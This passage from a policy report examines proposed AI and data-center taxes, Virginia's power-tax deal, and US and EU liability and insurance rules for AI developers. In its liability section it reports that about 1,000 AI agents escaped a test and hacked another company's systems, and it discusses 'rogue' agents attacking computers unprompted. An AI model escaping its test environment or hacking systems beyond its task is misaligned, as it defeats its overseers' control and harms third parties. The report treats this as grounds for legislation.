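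An AI tax with a dividend is the same type of policy, and it topped Verasight's list. The most likely reason for the difference is who seems to pay. A French driver sees a fuel tax at the pump and may have no other way to get to work. A tax on AI companies appears to fall on other, richer people, even if the companies later pass some of it on in higher prices. The French survey is therefore a poor guide to public support for a tax on training runs. It is more relevant to a token tax on consumers, which would appear on subscribers' bills, though few people depend on a chatbot as they depend on a car.

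Distrust of government may carry over more easily from carbon taxes to AI taxes. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. People who don't trust the government on AI may not believe that a tax would make AI safer, or that they would receive the dividend. Opponents of AI taxes have also had less time to campaign than opponents of carbon taxes. French voters had already lived with a rising carbon tax when Douenne and Fabre surveyed them, while Verasight's respondents were judging a proposal described in one sentence on a list.

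The climate findings are also more relevant to standards than to bans. The regulations that Canadians liked were mostly requirements for cleaner fuels, vehicles and power stations, which resemble AI guardrails more than a halt to training. The findings support the view that a tax is less popular than a safety standard, but they don't show how a tax compares with a pause.

### How much support counts in a legislature

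In a University of Maryland (2025) survey published that August, respondents took seriously the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still favored five proposals before Congress to regulate AI, as well as a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

Yet similar levels of support have had very different political effects. When Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers in late 2025, most of the Democrats who commented rejected it. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses on data centers, while leading Democrats were still avoiding his proposal to pause AI itself, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Pausing AI polls about as well as opposition to a local data center. But a data center can affect a particular town's electricity bills and water supply, so its opponents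 are more likely to organize and to vote on the issue.

Even on data centers, bills have been less strict than public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that about a dozen states were considering construction bans, but that there was little sign the strictest measures would advance. The bills making progress were generally modest. Local votes, such as those of November 2026, are a stronger test of public opinion than polls because the results affect the voters.

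Congress can also pursue policies the public dislikes. Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws have kept returning, although only 16% of respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes its own law, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

Agreement between the parties may not last, either. *How new issues become polarized* notes growing partisan divides on how to govern AI and fewer openings for cooperation since 2022. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. But in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose in both parties between early 2026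 and that summer (*AI W38 Topline*), from 53% to 58% of Republicans and from 77% to 80% of Democrats.

Stated support is therefore a poor predictor of which measure will pass. Public support probably helps get AI onto the agenda, and a measure that most voters oppose, such as a ban on all AI use, has little chance. But majorities accept guardrails, liability and a pause, and many voters would also tax AI companies. A legislator who wants to satisfy these voters can choose whichever measure provokes the least organized resistance.

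## Which taxes on AI and data centers have passed?

Members of Congress proposed many taxes on AI companies and data centers in 2026, but Congress enacted none of them. Among the states, Virginia approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use, and Arizona suspended a tax break meant to attract them. As far as the public record shows, neither state acted to slow frontier AI.

Congress had many possible taxes to choose from. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centers, ten on AI companies and their products, and fourteen on chips, data, automation, or business and wealth in general. Ramzanali, a policy director at Vanderbilt University, argues that tax breaks partly fund the AI boom. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI paid no federal corporate income tax because they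 made no profit. The paper's summary says taxes on AI could raise revenue, make data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power, but it doesn't mention preventing a catastrophe.

### The federal proposals

Five of the 2026 proposals show the range.

| Lead sponsor | What the tax would fall on | Rate | Who or what would benefit |
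|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | AI companies' tokens or revenue | 2% or 3% at first | A public jobs program |
| Sen. Ron Wyden (Democrat) | Revenue of data-center operators | Low single digits | Displaced workers |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Energy that data centers use | Not set | Health care, jobs and education |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas (Democrat) | Electricity that data centers use | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, toxic-waste cleanup and infrastructure |
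| Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) | Shares in large AI companies | 50%, once | Payments and services for all Americans |

Casar's bill is the most detailed attempt to tax AI itself. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House, 2026), H.R. 10044, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs on August 6.

1. The government identifies who owes the tax. It falls on certain companies that develop large general-purpose models, sell access to them or modify them, with exemptions for some research and nonprofit uses. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so in that case the tax falls on a company that deploys the model to reduce its workforce costs.
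2. The company multiplies the market value of the tokens its models process by 2%.
3. It multiplies its revenue from AI services, plus certain transactions with affiliated companies, by 3%.
4. It pays whichever amount is larger.
5. Both percentages rise if unemployment goes above 5%.

For example, a company with $10 billion of AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion would owe $300 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than 2% of its token value ($240 million). The token calculation determines the tax only when tokens are worth more than one and a half times revenue, which might happen if the company gave much of its service away. With the same revenue and tokens worth $20 billion, the company would owe $400 million.

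Casar told the newsletter DealBook, in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, that the bill uses two measures so that companies can't avoid the tax by changing the definition of a token. The unemployment trigger is cruder. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an entry in PolicyRisk's online bill tracker, identifies it as the U-4 rate, which counts unemployed people and those who have stopped looking because they think there is no work. U-4 rises in any recession, so the tax could go up even if nobody had lost a job to AI. A company with a more dangerous model would not pay a higher rate unless unemployment rose too.

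All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. The new administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits and unions to hire people for work such as child care and building homes. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, lists endorsements from large unions of teachers and public employees, whose members could expect some of these jobs. The theory of instrument choice predicts this kind of support from recipients, but the bill is still in committee.

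Casar comes closer than the other sponsors to wanting to slow AI down. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), an essay from May, he called slower adoption of AI by big companies "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adapt. But he was writing about employers' use of AI, not the training of more capable models. The essay also proposed that the tax take account of the computing power used to train and run models, but neither of the two measures in the August bill does so, which leaves training untaxed.

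### Taxes on data centers and a tax paid in shares

Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a white paper in August and draft legislation on October 23. The draft would tax data-center operators and end several federal tax breaks for data centers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). One of these breaks, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year of purchase instead of over several years.

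The plan was mild even before a committee had considered it. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) described the proposed rate as in the low single digits. The Tax Foundation noted that the sponsor's August version also exempted companies' own IT departments, small data centers, "internet infrastructure" and, for all but the largest operators, anything built before 2024.

Wyden released the tax proposal alongside a separate bill to expand unemployment insurance and support displaced workers. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Warren and Michael Bennet co-sponsored the worker bill. The committee's announcement lists no co-sponsors for the tax. That may be only because the tax was still a discussion draft, but it is also easier for politicians to sponsor a benefit than the tax that pays for it.

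Warren proposed her energy tax in a magazine article in May, along with a wealth tax and a minimum tax on corporations. Salinas's bill followed in August and would cover data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expected it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Raising that much at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would require data centers to keep using 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours a year. Salinas would divide the money among several existing purposes, each with its own supporters in Congress.

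Other Democrats also proposed funds to help workers. Senator Mark Kelly proposed taxing technology companies to pay for an "AI Horizon Fund" for people affected by job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), describes its funding as tied to AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly", which suggests that Warner was not trying to slow AI.

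Sanders proposed a much larger tax in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would have to issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to the government, which would then own half the company. The bill covers data centers, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI operations, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

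The company would pay no cash, so the tax would not directly reduce its training budget. But it would make raising money more expensive, because the government would receive one additional share for every share the company issued later. That could matter a good deal to developers that fund training by selling shares.

The tax could also slow AI through government control. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards. It would have to promote public safety, among other goals, even at the expense of other shareholders' profits. A cautious commission could press a company to delay a dangerous model, while one appointed by a president who favored rapid development might not. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies, which might prevent it from arranging a joint slowdown.

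### Why Congress has not acted

The sponsors described so far are all Democrats except Sanders, who usually votes with them. PolicyRisk lists only one other co-sponsor for Casar's bill, Democrat Ro Khanna, and does not list any votes on it. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

To use budget reconciliation, Democrats would need control of both chambers and a president willing to sign the tax. President Trump said in a social media post on August 31 that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Rohit Kumar, a tax adviser at the accounting firm PwC, told Leddy in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that he was "not hearing anything" about AI taxes from Republicans and expected Trump's post to make them more cautious.

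Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposes such taxes. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down," he said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). He added that development would move elsewhere and that he would rather the United States lead it than China. Casar answers the objection about China by saying he does not want a race in which workers in both countries lose.

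Rounds objects to slowing American AI by any method, which weakens the hope that a tax will win over conservatives by looking friendlier to markets than a ban. Sponsors could reassure him by keeping the tax too small to slow AI, but they would then have to give up using it for that purpose.

Not all Republicans agree with him. Josh Hawley of Missouri, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the push to tax them "not bad", though he then talked mainly about protecting workers and giving towns a say over data centers. Kumar named Hawley and Bernie Moreno of Ohio as populist Republicans who were more open to raising corporate taxes in general.

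Moreno has gone further than Hawley by proposing a federal tax equal to 100% of any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data center, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*. If a state forgave a data center $50 million in taxes, the company would owe the federal government $50 million. The plan is legally a tax, but its main effect would be to end subsidies, because states would have little reason to offer incentives that cost them revenue without making them more attractive to data centers.

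Republicans and Democrats have agreed more easily on gentler measures. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill from two Republican and two Democratic senators to improve the tracking of layoffs caused by AI. In the House, a Democrat and a Republican proposed a tax credit that would make adopting AI cheaper by covering 30% of what companies spend on training workers in AI skills, up to $2,500 per employee a year.

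### States and their tax breaks

For years, states competed for data centers, often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. By August 2026, a growing public backlash had led states to review these tax breaks and pass legislation on them (Sowers, 2026, *States consider ending data center tax breaks*).

Arizona's budget suspended its sales-tax exemption for data-center operators through 2029. Priest (2026), in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, reports that data centers had become the main subject of the legislative session after residents objected to proposed projects. Governor Katie Hobbs and her fellow Democrats said the fight was not over. Because Republicans controlled the legislature, the suspension needed Republican votes, which no federal AI tax has yet come close to attracting.

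Withdrawing a tax break costs a company as much as a new tax of the same size, but it appeals to different people. A conservative can oppose both special taxes on AI and subsidies for it. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, opposes blocking data centers but would start by "nixing all the subsidies". The market-friendly argument does seem to help here, because ending a tax break moves the industry towards the same tax treatment as other businesses.

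That also limits how much such a measure can raise the price of computing. If a state charges a 6% sales tax and exempts servers, ending the exemption adds only $6 million to a $100 million order. Making computing much more expensive would require a special tax, which many of the same conservatives would oppose.

### The Virginia deal

Virginia is the only state discussed here that passed a special tax. Democrats in the state Senate wanted to repeal its sales-tax exemption for data centers, which was worth nearly $2 billion a year to the industry. Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democrats in the House of Delegates refused, arguing that repeal would amount to breaking a contract with the companies and could damage the state's reputation with business.

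The dispute held up the state budget for months and threatened to cause Virginia's first government shutdown. On June 19, 2026, House and Senate leaders reached a deal, as Aton (2026) reported in *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Data centers would keep the exemption but pay a new, temporary and capped tax on their electricity use, estimated to cost the industry $600 million a year.

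In the same deal, lawmakers agreed to spend nearly half of Virginia's revenue from a carbon market on rebates for electricity customers. The state was about to rejoin the market, which is run by northeastern states, and its largest utility planned to add about $13 a month to customers' bills to cover the cost. The two chief negotiators, Senator L. Louise Lucas and Delegate Luke Torian, presented the whole budget as a way to make Virginia more affordable for families.

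*Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Virginia had approved the tax by June 24. The state kept the industry's existing exemption, which is worth roughly $2 billion.

| Outcome | Value of the exemption, per year | Power tax, per year | Net benefit to the industry, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
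| The June deal | $2 billion | $600 million | $1.4 billion |
| Repeal of the exemption | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The deal left the industry paying $600 million a year more than before, but about $1.4 billion less than it would have paid under repeal, a saving of about 70%. It can therefore be counted as a tax increase relative to the earlier law or a continuing subsidy relative to repeal.

The $1.4 billion comes from comparing only these two provisions and leaves out other taxes that data centers pay. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County alone, a center of the industry in northern Virginia, expected about $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them in 2026. Opponents argue that the exemptions cost much more than the property taxes bring in. The table therefore shows how much the legislature gave up in the deal, but not whether data centers are a net gain for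 Virginia's public finances.

The power tax should raise about a third as much in one state as Salinas expects her tax to raise nationwide. But the deal still encourages companies to expand, because the exemption makes servers cheaper to buy, even though the tax makes them more expensive to run. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026), the exemption even covers replacement equipment. A cap weakens the tax further, because once payments reach it, using more electricity doesn't increase the tax.

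### Why these measures passed

Arizona and Virginia both acted on local complaints. Arizonans objected to particular projects, and Virginia's negotiators were concerned about the cost of living. Legislators have no such local complaints to act on when people fear a future catastrophe.

Both states also acted through their budgets. A bill like Casar's can sit in committee without immediate consequence, but a state that fails to pass a budget may have to close its offices. In Virginia, the risk of a shutdown gave each side a reason to compromise. States also can't borrow as freely as the federal government, so $600 million a year is more useful to them than a similar sum would be to Congress.

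Both states also had a large tax break to argue about. Virginia kept its tax break, but repealing it would have cost the industry more than three times as much as the power tax, which made the tax the moderate option. If the Senate had started by asking for a $600 million tax, it might well have had to settle for less. Advocates of an AI tax might therefore do better when a harsher measure also has a real chance of passing.

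Some of these conditions exist in Congress. Data centers receive valuable federal tax breaks, and members of both parties hear complaints about them. But nothing has forced Congress to decide, and Republican leaders have had little reason to bring the proposals to a vote. Wyden's or Moreno's ideas would have a better chance in a large tax bill that Congress had to pass, such as one extending expiring tax cuts, than as separate bills.

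The state measures are modest evidence that charges on the AI industry can pass, and they fit the prediction that the ones that pass will be small or full of concessions. Virginia's power tax applies to data centers' electricity whatever they use it for, so it does not single out frontier AI. TaxProf Blog interprets it as a way to recover the costs that data centers impose on others. Spanberger and the House Democrats opposed repeal partly because it might drive business away, and the version they could accept was less likely to do so.

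## Have liability and insurance rules found broader support?

Unlike federal AI taxes, liability for AI has Republican support. In the autumn of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Josh Hawley and several Democrats in Congress all argued that AI companies should pay for the harm their systems cause. But Bessent wanted to rely on existing law, while Hawley and the Democrats wanted to change it. Congress had passed none of their bills by early December.

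### The Trump administration's position

The administration responded to calls for a slowdown by supporting liability. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give the companies a "liability exemption", as Bracken reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He said the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate".

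Amodei had asked for something narrower, a waiver that would let companies discuss safety together without breaking antitrust law. But Bessent's suspicion had some basis, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. Pringle notes in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) that Bessent then told CNBC the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

By October the administration had made statements about the policy but still had not written a bill. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. On October 9 a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told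 companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify a penalty.

The standard of fault was therefore whatever existing law requires. For most accidents that means carelessness, or a defective product if a court accepts that an AI model is a product. For hacking it usually means intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who helped design Rhode Island's strict liability bill, warned that existing law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a person could be prosecuted (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Weil calls for three changes to close such gaps in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026).

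Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, has more faith in the civil courts. He told a Senate hearing on September 30 that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support claims against AI companies. But he agreed that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

The administration offered liability in place of new safety rules, but its version added nothing to developers' existing legal obligations. Its refusal to exempt companies still has some value, because it denies them the protection from lawsuits that the theory of instrument choice predicts they will seek. The refusal did not cover every kind of liability, however, since in November the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to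 Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That limit probably applies to government penalties and leaves victims free to sue. The Fulcrum describes earlier federal recommendations, apparently the White House's own from March, that advised Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers responsible when someone else misuses their tools.

### The bills in Congress

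Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has backed two liability bills. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog about product liability, lists four grounds on which the bill would let people sue: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, and strict liability for a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous.

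The second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, followed a series of hacking incidents. In July 2026, roughly 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced on October 1 that they would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate rules for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

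Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act six days later. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). A third party is someone who neither developed nor used the AI, such as a bank attacked by another company's agent. The draft goes further than the Hawley–Murphy bill because a developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

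| Proposal | Who could sue | For what harm | Standard of fault | Backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's position | Anyone who already can | Whatever existing law covers | Usually carelessness or a defect; intent for hacking | Bessent, Sacks | No bill |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals, groups of victims | Harm from AI products | Carelessness, broken promises or a dangerous defect | Durbin (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) | Introduced in September 2025 |
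| AI Agent Accountability Act | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably victims | Hacking by AI agents | For developers, failure to take reasonable precautions | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties | Harm from AI agents | None; reasonable care is no defense | Trahan (Democrat) | Draft, October 2026 |

Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy had formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, mentions only plans to. It is also unclear how easily victims could use the bill. The hacking law already allows some private lawsuits, but Ohm suggested that Congress add a right for consumers to sue developers and deployers over attacks by AI agents.

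The bills' liability standards matter more than their labels because they can produce different outcomes in the same case. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly and installs sensible safeguards, but the agent still breaks into a bank. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer would probably owe nothing. Under the AI LEAD Act's strict liability, the bank would still have to show that the agent was defective. Under the CLAIM Act, the developer would pay. Only the CLAIM Act would make developers pay for the risk that remains after they have been careful, which most worries people who want to slow frontier AI.

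It is also the bill with no Republican sponsor. That is weak evidence, since new drafts often have no co-sponsors, and the SAFE AI Act, a broader discussion draft with one Republican backer, includes liability for unintended actions. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also put strict liability in a discussion draft, but hers works through product law, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. Republicans seem more willing to accept liability when the victim has to identify wrongdoing by the company or a defect in its product.

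Even that view is unusual in the party. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) places Hawley at odds with the White House and many other Republicans. At Hawley's own hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa talked mostly about staying ahead of China. Republicans make the same objection to AI taxes, and they would make it just as much to a liability rule strong enough to slow development.

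State legislatures have gone further, with narrower rules. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. SB 243, enacted the same year, lets people sue companion chatbot operators for injuries caused by violations of the law's safety requirements. Neither law makes a careful frontier developer liable for a disaster. Liability has drawn more bipartisan sponsorship than taxes have, but nothing California enacted would obviously cost the industry as much as Virginia's $600 million power tax.

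### Why liability appeals to opponents of taxes

Senator Josh Hawley bases his case for liability on responsibility. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office, quotes him comparing AI to a toy car. If the toy breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue the maker, and he asks why AI should be different. Conservatives can accept this argument without believing that government should manage the industry, and progressives can accept it as a way to restrain big companies. A tax lacks this moral appeal because careful and careless developers pay the same rate.

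Liability also needs no new agency, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act emphasizes that the bill doesn't prescribe particular steps for companies. For a Republican who opposes a new AI regulator, liability may be the only acceptable way to respond to voters worried about AI.

The timing of the cost also helps liability rules win support. A tax of $10 million a year costs a developer the same on average as a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion court judgment, but under the liability rule there is about a 90% chance that the developer pays nothing in the first ten years. A legislator who votes for the tax will soon hear complaints from the company, while one who votes for liability may have left office before any judgment is paid.

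That delay weakens liability as a deterrent. Managers who expect to sell their shares within five years, or who think a disaster is very unlikely, may hardly change their plans. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as a direct financial reason to test models before release, but it can be one only if decision-makers take a possible court judgment seriously.

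Lawyers who represent injured people are an organized lobby for liability. Their national association, the American Association for Justice, endorsed the AI LEAD Act. These lawyers would earn fees from successful cases, so they have a lasting interest in liability, much as public-sector unions have in the jobs that Casar's tax would fund.

Politicians can also endorse liability without voting for anything, because people can already sue AI companies under existing law, whereas an AI tax requires new legislation. This probably explains much of liability's broad support. Bessent could demand that companies take responsibility while opposing new regulation, but he could not have demanded an AI tax without calling for a new law.

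### What holds it back

Companies can calculate a tax in advance but can't know what a jury will award, so critics of the AI LEAD Act focus on its broad terms. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objects that the bill's definition of harm includes emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior". *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, points out that the bill doesn't define "manifestly unreasonable" design. In some cases a court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that occurred, without proof of what went wrong.

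Victims have a good reason to want that last provision. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which also campaigns for a pause, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory and out of their reach. Its model bill would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, as the law does for other extremely hazardous activities. Limiting the rule to catastrophes would spare companies many small claims about hurt feelings or bad advice, but they would still face the largest and least predictable claims.

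Trial lawyers' support for liability bills can put off Republicans, who have campaigned for decades to limit lawsuits against business. Trial lawyers have mostly donated to Democrats, so a conservative who first sees a bill as a matter of responsibility may soon see it as a gift to the other party's donors. Some Republicans have proposed reducing developers' liability instead. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill to protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, though not when the developer was reckless.

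The remaining dispute is over who should pay. A developer trains the model, another company may adapt it, and a third may give it access to customers' accounts, so each can blame the others. The Future of Life Institute says developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms that can do little to test or repair the underlying model. Developers can reply that they don't control what a customer tells an agent to do.

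Blackburn's draft would sometimes make an AI system's developer and deployer each liable for the whole loss. If a court awarded patients $10 million and blamed a hospital and an AI developer equally, the patients could collect the full amount from either. If the hospital had only $1 million, the developer would pay the other $9 million. This protects the patients, but large developers will fight it because they usually have the most money. State bills differ, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm*. Some would make developers and deployers jointly liable, and others would protect companies that follow recognized risk-management practices. The second approach fits the prediction that developers will try to get a safety standard instead of strict liability.

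Who pays affects how much liability slows frontier AI. If users pay, they may buy less or choose safer models, but this affects the developer only through its sales. If the developer pays, it has to consider the cost before it trains or releases its next model.

### Two European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability laws, which makes the European Union a useful test of what passes outside American politics. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people win negligence cases by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to establish that fault.

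The revised Product Liability Directive is stricter. It replaces a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were careful, and it clarifies that software, including AI, is a product. It also removes countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

The EU adopted the stricter law, the revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

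A likely reason is that the successful directive updated a familiar law. European manufacturers had been subject to strict product liability for almost forty years, and blocking the revision would have left them with the old law and continuing uncertainty about software. The AI Liability Directive would have changed national negligence rules, which vary considerably, for a single technology. Its opponents could also argue that the EU's AI Act and the new product liability law already did enough.

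Timing also mattered, because negotiators finished the product law before European leaders turned to competitiveness and simpler regulation. The AI Liability Directive had waited while they settled the AI Act, and by then the political mood had changed. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, but they show that a stricter liability standard isn't necessarily harder to enact when it is part of a general law.

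This success has limited value for slowing frontier AI. The new directive compensates individuals for injury, damage to personal property and lost data. It does not compensate a company whose business an AI agent has disrupted, so the bank in the earlier example would need another legal basis for its claim. The directive also applies only when the product is defective. American sponsors of product liability for AI could also extend a familiar law, but the result would probably have much the same gaps.

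### Insurance mandates

No legislature appears to have enacted an insurance mandate for frontier AI. Compulsory insurance is common in other fields, including driving, and sounds less hostile to business than a tax. But a mandate large enough to matter in a catastrophe would require coverage that insurers may not sell. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies.

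Congress passed an insurance mandate for nuclear power in 1957 as part of a bargain that helped the industry grow. The Price–Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy as much private insurance as they could, which was then about $60 million. The government added $500 million in coverage, and the law capped liability for an accident at the total. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors without such a cap. AI developers might accept a similar bargain, but it could speed up frontier AI instead of slowing it.

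Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, asks what would make a mandate reduce harm. Insurance can do the opposite, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counteract it by charging riskier companies more, inspecting them, leaving them to pay part of any loss, or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the research.)

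The potential gain from requiring insurance is largest for disasters that would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company has $20 billion, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its AI causes $100 billion of damage. Without insurance, the company can lose only its $20 billion, so it has reason to treat the risk as a cost of $20 million a year, although the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the law requires $50 billion of cover and the insurer prices the risk correctly, the company pays a premium of about $50 million a year and could still lose its own $20 billion. Its expected cost is then about $70 million a year.

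The calculation depends on an insurer that can estimate the risk and has no reason to underprice it. Trout discusses critics of regulation by insurance, who have found that some insurers cut prices to win customers or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate for a few major developers, with a large amount of coverage for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialized insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. In a mutual, each developer would share the losses from its rivals' accidents, so it would have reason to want those rivals inspected.

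Trout also wants to forbid developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. A captive would leave the risk with the developer and give no outsider the power to refuse cover. Trout thinks the scheme works best alongside liability that does not depend on fault, or that the law assigns to a single party.

These conditions make a useful mandate much harder to enact than it first appears. Congress would have to accept a liability standard like the CLAIM Act's, create or encourage a monopoly insurer, and require cover that the market does not now offer. A broad mandate with low limits would be easier to enact because ordinary insurers could sell the cover, large developers could afford it, and legislators could say that AI companies were insured. Trout considers this the worse option because it would focus on routine risks, where the market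 and ordinary liability already give companies some reason to be careful.

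## Have bans and pauses been harder to pass?

Some bans and pauses have passed more easily than any AI tax, but they all apply to data centers. In July 2026 New York's governor paused permits for large new sites, and on one day in November local voters in five states approved 20 bans or pauses. No American government has forbidden the training of frontier models. How hard a prohibition is to pass seems to depend mostly on how much it forbids and how large an area it covers.

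### New York's two pauses

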